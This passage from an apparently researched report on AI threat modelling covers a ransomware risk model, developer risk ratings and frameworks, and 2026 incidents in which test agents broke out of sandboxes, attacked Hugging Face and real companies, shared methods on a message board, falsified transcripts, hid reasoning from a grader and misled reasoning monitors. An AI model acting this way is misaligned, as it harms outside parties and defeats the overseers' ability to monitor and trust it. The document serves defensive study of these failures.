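In the SaferAI work, Murray and colleagues try to combine all this evidence in one calculation. They choose scenarios, split each into factors, estimate the risk without AI, pick measurements that track AI's abilities, ask experts how those abilities would change each factor, and simulate the total risk. The risk in each scenario is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

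#### The attack without AI

In their most fully documented scenario, a ransomware gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands money. The steps come from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and the estimate for each step assumes that the previous one worked.

| Step | Most likely value | Plausible range |
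|---|---|---|
| Get in through the web application | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain an administrator's privileges | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Stay in contact with the infected machines | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

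Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is about $550,000. With ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, the annual damage is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

Murray and colleagues check this against what criminals appear to earn. The figures imply that each gang member makes about $210,000 a year before costs, which Murray and colleagues consider plausible. The check would catch an error of a factor of 50, but probably not an error of a factor of 3.

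#### How benchmark scores enter

The model uses two sets of hacking tasks to measure AI's abilities. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each set. For each step of the attack, they asked experts how likely the gang would be to succeed with an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

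This makes the threat model easy to revise. When a new model comes out, the developer finds the hardest task it can solve and looks up the corresponding estimates, without consulting the experts again. The October 2025 calculation used a model that solved 55% of Cybench and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. A later model would be placed higher on the same scale. But once a model can solve every task, the scale can't show whether its successors are more capable.

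Some of the links between tasks and steps are weak. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, and Murray and colleagues concede that neither is ideal for ransom negotiations. They used Cybench's cryptography puzzles for the negotiation step, reasoning that stronger encryption might put victims in a worse bargaining position.

#### The experts and their simulated colleagues

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert considered ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again.

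The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. One gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, which suggests that they had overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

Because this process takes weeks or months, human experts did it for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, more than ten times larger in some comparisons.

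If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low, but there are no outcome data to settle this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that some workshop participants worried that simulated experts lack empirical validation. Others were interested in them because real experts are scarce, expensive and seldom know both AI and the field where the harm would occur.

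#### Results and uncertainty

AI at the level of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. That increase is based almost entirely on the simulated experts' general impressions, because no benchmark measured persuasion. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some extreme cases and lowered the average, so the method itself caused at least part of the fall.

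For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' answers led to these figures, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets:

| | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Annual damage | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

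The most likely damage roughly doubles from the first column to the second, but the top of the first column's range is about 200 times the bottom. Some of the uncertainty, such as how many gangs exist, affects both columns, so the comparison is probably more reliable than either figure alone. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the model to set priorities.

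The $103 million can't be compared directly with the original $102 million to judge what AI added, because the two figures come from different calculations. The original multiplies the most likely value of each factor, while the table gives the most likely value of the simulated total, which is lower because several steps have long tails towards failure. Multiplying the most likely values for the October 2025 steps gives an 11% chance of success instead of 1.6%, and the 11% is the fair figure to compare with 6.4%.

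#### What the calculation leaves out

The SaferAI model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which is where a red team's results would enter. That factor should apply only to the damage that AI adds, since the gangs would still attack without it. If AI raised annual damage from $100 million to $200 million, and 30% of gangs could get past the safeguards, the damage would be

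$100 million + 0.3 × $100 million = $130 million.

The red team's attack success rate can't simply replace the 30%, because a jailbreak that works once in a hundred tries is enough for a gang that tries a thousand times, and gangs can share jailbreaks with each other.

The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which presents another harm-based cyber model, leaves it out too and describes its total as an upper bound. That holds only if the other estimates are sound, and the paper calls its success probability for elite intrusions a placeholder.

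A more basic objection is that experts might estimate the damage from a new model better if asked for it directly. They could then consider what the formula omits, such as more gangs joining in when attacks become profitable, or firms spending more on defence after heavy losses. But two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and defenders can't tell from a total which step to block. It would be sensible to get both a direct estimate and one from the formula, and to investigate any large gap between them.

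Supporters of quantitative models often cite nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and the commission partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that minor faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with minor faults. This is a good argument for publishing rough models so that others can criticise them, but a weaker one for trusting their overall risk estimates, because ransomware gangs, unlike faulty valves, adapt to defences.

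### When the model is the threat actor

A developer also has to consider misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The harm pathway then starts with the model rather than an outside attacker. To sabotage safety research, for example, a model would need a reason, a task that gave it the opportunity, a way to avoid detection, and enough time to do lasting damage.

Evidence about the model's goals is the hardest to obtain because a new model has no track record, whereas a company can study how ransomware gangs make money. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats sabotage as a separate threat model and bases its argument on two kinds of evidence. The first is prior expectation, based on what Anthropic has seen in earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers find it to deliberately produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model. The second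 is direct assessment, which found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited, context-dependent misalignment.

The first kind of evidence, experience with earlier models, gets weaker as models improve because it is less informative about much more capable ones. The second kind is unreliable if a model recognises a test and hides its abilities or its misalignment. Casper and Mindermann warn that this may happen and call for evaluations that still work when it does. They add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which makes the oversight harder for people to check.

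There is some evidence of concealment. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, describes a training episode in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview reasoned about how to hide its actions from a grader and left that reasoning out of its written notes. Anthropic says that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model. IST also highlights Anthropic's new 24-hour alignment review, which takes place before an agent is deployed widely inside the company. The timing makes sense because a model that might sabotage research can do so before any customer has access to it.

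### How the ratings changed

Developers have revised several of these threat models within months.

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic rates misalignment risk from its deployed models "very low" |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives misalignment risk as "very low" |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's new risk report raises the rating to "low" |
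| September 2026 | OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model in cyber capability |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives misalignment risk as "low" |

OpenAI described the February rating as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. Applying safeguards before the evidence is conclusive seems right when a mistake could be severe, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret. A "High" rating could mean that a model had passed the threshold or that OpenAI could not rule it out.

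*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's first rating of the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe, calling it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic changed the rating in the August 2026 report, a few weeks before the Opus 5.5 card. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cyber security incidents, which included AI agents acting against real systems during tests. These incidents were evidence of how the models had behaved, which a benchmark of their capabilities would not have provided.

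Anthropic gives no numbers for "low" or "very low." If "very low" meant one chance in 1,000 and "low" meant one in 100, the risk had risen tenfold, but a reader can't tell whether Anthropic meant anything close to those figures.

Outside estimates of AI's abilities have changed quickly too. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By February 2026 the institute's estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Capabilities would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. A developer that had planned its safeguards around the first estimate could have had a model cross its next capability threshold months earlier than expected.

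### What the frameworks require

Three company frameworks and one European code set most of the rules for how frontier developers model threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act.

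| Framework | Risk modelling | Outside testing | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk reports that set out threat models, evidence and safeguards | Outside review of risk reports, with rules on choosing reviewers and giving them access | Rules on when new risk reports are due |
| OpenAI | Thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities | Third-party tests when OpenAI considers them warranted and feasible | In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules |
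| Google DeepMind | Capability levels based on routes to severe harm | Outside experts where the company considers them appropriate | Repeated early-warning tests and periodic review |
| EU Code | Scenarios and risk models for each systemic risk, including cyber attack and loss of control | Independent evaluators, with limited exceptions | Framework review at least yearly, and a new model report if the old justification no longer holds |

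The Code also calls for a new report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months. Like the email company's policy, it therefore combines a review date with event triggers.

The Code requires independent evaluation by default, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, largely decide for themselves when they need independent evaluation. The Code lets each developer define the level of risk it considers acceptable, but the developer has to justify that level to the EU's AI Office.

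The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, calls the European measures the most comprehensive in place. It notes that whether the strictest duties apply depends mainly on the computing power used to build a model, although the European Commission can also designate models by capability. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is an even less direct measure of actual harm than a benchmark score.

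### Developers as judges of their own thresholds

The main criticism of the company frameworks is that the same firm sets the threshold, decides whether its model has crossed it, and can rewrite the rule afterwards. Thresholds defined in words rather than numbers give the firm more discretion. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and reasonable people could disagree about whether the same test results meet it.

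Anthropic's policy is the clearest example of rules that change over time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy reached version 3.4 less than five months later. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but was not slowing development overall.

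Anthropic (2026) replies that it has learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and that the new version makes its decisions more transparent and accountable. Both points have some merit. A threshold that nobody may change would soon be useless, for the same reasons as any other fixed threat model. The risk reports also reveal a lot. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that his initial scepticism was wrong, because the August report disclosed alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld.

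More disclosure doesn't replace a commitment to act. During 2026, Anthropic's assessment of misalignment became more pessimistic while its promise about pausing became weaker. A developer can describe a threat honestly and still have a weak rule for what to do when it grows, so readers should check the threat model and the rule separately. A developer needs new evidence to change its threat model, and if it changes the rule, it needs to explain why the old response is no longer necessary or possible. Competition may explain why a developer won't pause alone, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the model.

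Critics often propose thresholds based on harm, such as a maximum expected damage per year, which would be harder to reinterpret. Such thresholds are difficult to apply to cybercrime because nobody knows the current damage to within a factor of 100. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveyed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. A developer therefore can't show that its model has added less than $100 billion to the total. Better incident reporting would help, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that the EU AI Act and a new Californian law could provide it.

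Outside evaluators can already check parts of the argument. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, independently reviewed the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, and Anthropic published the review alongside an internal one. The AI Security Institute's revised growth estimates are a public measure of cyber capability that didn't come from a company selling the models. Outside evaluators can find errors in a developer's reasoning and run tests the developer didn't think of, but they usually depend on the developer for access, and neither METR nor the institute can stop a release. Their work is most useful when the developer has said beforehand which result would change its decision, as the email company did with its 12% limit on obedience.

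## The 2026 tests in which AI agents reached real systems

When testers evaluate a model's hacking abilities, they often switch off some of the released version's safeguards. The threat models behind these tests mainly cover what people might do with the model after release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents had attacked real organisations during such a test. All three had given too little attention in their threat models to the risks of the test itself.

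### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent tries to exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox with no direct internet access. An internal package service fetched any software the agents needed to install. OpenAI assumed that this service would keep the agents off the internet, and that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate.

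Both assumptions were false. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI explains that agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to get out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and copied four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

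Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. But OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble:

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file | No response at the time |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
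| 27 June | Their activity set off a security alert | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | They overloaded the service, and responders found that they had administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and removed a shared credential |
| 8 July | They reached the internet again, a day after the tests resumed | No response until a new alert on 19 July |

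Any of the first four events could have triggered a revision of the threat model. The repair in early July stopped particular attacks but left others of the same class possible, because agents could still reach a complicated service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI removed the service from that environment only after the attack on Hugging Face.

The tasks also gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs for the main model involved.

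#### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They held back because they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, although METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. In METR's account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If so, hiding the answers better would not have removed their main reason to attack.

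The accounts also differ on tampering. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says it observed attempts to alter records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different records. Either way, a tester should keep at least one log that the agent can't reach.

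METR's investigation is strongest on what the agents did in the week of the attack. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's response, so METR can't confirm what OpenAI reports about them.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents across six runs. All three incidents occurred in tests conducted with Irregular, an outside contractor.

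Each test asked the model to break into a fictional organisation's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that there was no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, there was. The models didn't have to break out of anything:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained access to several hundred rows of production data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real.
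- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed, although the earliest of these runs dated from April. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its systems would ever have caught the runs.

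That criticism looked stronger in September, when Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

#### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

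The new explanation is based on experiments as well as a closer reading. Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model, whose decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July, continued the attack in most of the reruns.

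Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's testers deliberately gave agents internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off, so that the agents would have the tools that a capable human attacker would have. They assumed that agents would use the connection to download tools, and that models with alignment training did not need to be told to leave real people alone.

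AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

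A general security monitor detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The threat model was therefore out of date, even though the test procedure had hardly changed.

As at OpenAI, some tasks were faulty. A mistake in the prompt led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't be the whole cause, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

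### What to add to the threat model

These incidents suggest four additions to the threat model for any test of a capable agent.

| Addition | What the testers had assumed | Question to answer before the test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent under test as a threat actor | It would attack only the target | What could it reach if it ignored the instructions? |
| The contractor and its configuration | The contractor's environment matched the prompt | Who checked the connection, and when? |
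| Many agents acting together | Each run was separate | What can one agent leave for another to find? |
| Third parties outside the test | Nobody outside could be affected | Who could be harmed, and who would warn them? |

Testers can describe an agent as they would any other threat actor. Its goal is to complete the task, and its access includes every service it can reach. The test is meant to measure its skill, so nobody knows that beforehand. The containment should therefore be strong enough to hold a more skilled attacker than the previous model proved to be.

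A contractor's mistake can affect several developers. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the site's earlier report of breaches at three labs that shared one vendor. Each developer should itself check the contractor's environment, because a statement in the prompt that there is no internet access is an unverified assumption.

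Testers run agents so many times that even a rare escape can become likely. If an agent finds a way out in one run in 10,000, the chance of at least one escape in 20,000 independent runs is about 86%. When agents can communicate, the first to succeed can show the others how. At OpenAI, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In a milder case at AISI, one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. A threat model that rates one agent in one sandbox would miss both the effect of repeated runs and the sharing between agents.

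Third parties had to provide some of the protection that the testers had not. The package registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package, and the open-source maintainer turned down its code. None of these third parties had agreed to take part in a test. The rules of engagement should name someone who will quickly contact outsiders affected by a test, and the testers' logs should be detailed enough to identify them.

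The email company has the same problem on a smaller scale. If one of the dummy addresses in its test installation belongs to a real person outside the company and the installation can send external mail, a successful attack would reach that person. The company should add "the test installation cannot send external mail" to its list of assumptions, assign it an owner, and check it before every test.

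### Pauses and new rules

All three organisations stopped some of their work. The table shows what had restarted by the end of August 2026.

| Organisation | What it stopped | Position at the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitGym, from 20 July, and all training and use of the main model involved, from 25 July | Each workload needs its own approval to restart |
| OpenAI | Some other training | The pause lasted two weeks |
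| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations, from 23 July | Internal and external tests had resumed under new rules |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Most had resumed after several weeks, but some still awaited manual review or better monitoring |
| AISI | All related evaluations, and internal access to the most capable models, from 28 July | Testers must justify internet access for each evaluation |

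Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's training pause. Anthropic states its position in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

#### Containment

OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls. The separation matters more than the number of layers, because one flaw in a shared package service could defeat every layer that depends on it.

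Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules, which it also follows itself:

- Run the test without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are in scope.
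- Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the agent leaves the scope.

The second rule amounts to red teaming the test environment before using it. Anthropic also wants limits worded as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that there is no access. The July incidents show why, since the claim of no access was false, didn't forbid anything, and gave the models reason to treat real systems as simulated.

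#### Monitoring and the authority to stop

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and evaluations. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is saying this in hindsight, and an alert alone might not have helped, since staff had investigated one on 27 June and let the run continue. The new rule for serious alerts may be a more important change. OpenAI expects people who receive one to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

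Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests, but the testers should still have an alarm based on network traffic alone. AISI discovered its incident from network traffic.

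### Were these ordinary configuration errors?

These incidents arguably add little to what security engineers already know. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential, Anthropic didn't verify that a sandbox was sealed, and AISI had no monitor designed for the test. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warnings and weak governance. The Next Web considers Anthropic's cases a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

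This view is largely right about the remedy. Narrow permissions, separate networks and verified settings are established precautions that would have prevented much of the harm. Researchers who study computer viruses already assume that a sample will attack whatever it can reach.

As an explanation it is weaker, and AISI's results are the best evidence against it. The internet connection there was a decision, so nobody could have found it by checking for mistakes in the network settings. The models also behaved differently under broadly the same conditions. AISI traced two of the unsanctioned actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Mythos 5, which gives these figures:

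| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The shares differ more than one would expect if an open connection were enough to explain them. The comparison is rough because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, and a less capable model might have stayed in bounds only because it got stuck sooner. But the differences fit Anthropic's finding that three of its models responded differently to evidence about what they were attacking.

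OpenAI's case falls in between, because a check of the settings would have found the shared credential but not the unknown flaws. The established way to guard against unknown flaws is to add independent layers of defence, but a team will build those layers only if its threat model includes an attacker who might get through the first one. Anthropic acknowledges that a range containing only fictional scenarios can seem low-risk, and says "we need to change how we model such threats".

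Existing security practice therefore seems to cover how to contain a hostile agent, but not why an agent becomes hostile to outsiders while doing an assigned task. Ordinary security checklists do not include impossible tasks or training that rewards cheating. These factors do not fully explain the behaviour either, since Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one.

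The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to run the models and analyse their training data. Without that access, a security audit can find an open connection but probably can't establish why one model used it to attack strangers and another did not. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

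## Judging whether the work is good enough

Someone who reviews a threat model and a red-team report has to decide whether other people can rely on them. The reviewer can check the listed threats fairly easily, for example by asking an engineer whether an outsider could edit the shared documents, but finding threats that are missing from the list is harder.

Researchers measure these two things as precision, the share of listed threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that are listed. If a team lists 20 threats, 15 of them real, and the system faces 50 real threats in total, the list has 75% precision and 30% recall.

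### How well people find threats

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured both for STRIDE. In the first two years of the study, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a newspaper's digital publishing system, using about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of possible threats. Two security experts marked the results.

On average, a student team listed 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. The work took about 25 hours, and writing up the threats took half of that. The best team missed 2 threats, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more, and the students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more threats. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a team's confidence or to the hours it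 spent.

For the recall figure, the experts counted a threat as missed if a team gave no example of an applicable entry in STRIDE's catalogue. Threats outside the catalogue couldn't lower the score, so the students may have missed more than the figure shows. But some of the missed entries may have been trivial.

Later experiments compared two ways of using STRIDE. Analysts can examine each element of the diagram in turn, or each interaction, such as a sensor sending data to a server. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated an earlier experiment on a home monitoring system and, like the original, found no significant difference in precision between the two.

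| Experiment | Participants | Precision | Recall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing system, first two years | 41 students | 81% | 36% | 25 hours |
| Publishing system with access controls, third year | 16 students | 76% | 31% | 74 hours |
| Home monitoring, original | 110 students | 62% by element, 58% by interaction | Differed significantly between the two methods | 3.5 and 4 hours |
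| Home monitoring, replication | 45 students | 40% by element, 43% by interaction | Not measured | 2.3 and 1.9 hours |

The teams in the replication had two members instead of three to five, and about half as much time, which may explain their lower precision. The marking was also strict, because an entry without a clear description counted as wrong.

In both home monitoring experiments, teams found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four kinds. A reviewer could start by looking for gaps in those two categories. At the email company, the reviewer would ask whether the logs record who wrote each sentence of a reply, and what an outsider could get the assistant to do with its permissions.

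All these participants were students, and professionals may do better. In an industry case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared considering risk from the start with leaving it until the end. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who left it until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. These results give some support to early ranking, which Shostack warns against, but they also fit his concern that people who rank early will overlook other threats.

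Much less is known about reviewers. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for an experiment, points out that earlier studies of threat analysis had not investigated how to help people judge whether a listed threat is real.

### Threat models written by language models

Tests of language models have mostly covered smaller tasks than writing a threat model. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories, and the best accuracy was 72%. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may do better. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) compares general models with ones trained on security and telecommunications data, but it uses only six threats, so one extra correct answer in a single pass raises accuracy by 17 percentage points.

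Classifying a threat already described is also much easier than thinking of one. A model could correctly classify every threat it is given but never generate the one in which an outsider asks the email assistant for its file names.

*SMSI* (2026) automates more of the process, from a system's design to a ranked list of security controls. Its case study covers one system with nine components and 199 known software vulnerabilities. A general language model's first suggestion was correct 51.8% of the time, compared with less than 15% for models that match texts by similarity. The paper claims the software saves days of expert work if analysts review the output. The software used a fixed copy of a vulnerability database, so the threat model would start to go out of date as soon as someone published a new vulnerability.

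*ThreatForest* (2026) presents a tool that reads source code and produces attack trees with mitigations. According to the paper, the tool can't be compared directly with earlier ones because none produces the same output. A buyer would still want to know how many of the threats it lists are real and how many more an expert could add. None of the results above gives precision and recall for a complete threat model, so they can't show whether software does better than the students.

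Even a complete comparison would depend on the reference results it uses. According to *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), researchers have typically compared results with human work, often a reference threat model written by one expert. A tool could then score lower for finding a real threat that the expert missed. Applications with known flaws are a more reliable reference, but only for those flaws. The email company could run a similar test by giving a tool the description of its assistant from before the red team's visit and checking whether the tool predicts the leak of file names.

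Language models can also produce more threats than anyone has time to check. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidate threats for *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. At five minutes each, one person would need about 140 hours to check them. Someone also has to be able to act on the results. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka interviewed 15 people, mainly software engineers and security experts, about what makes information in tool-generated threat reports actionable. They note that earlier research had focused on the tools' features rather than the contents of the reports.

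### How far the catalogues reach

If a team says it checked its threat model against a well-known catalogue, a reviewer needs to know what the catalogue covers to judge how useful the check was. Nguyen and colleagues organised threats specific to multi-agent systems into 193 main items and scored 16 frameworks against them. They gave a framework 1 point for minimal guidance on an item, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation.

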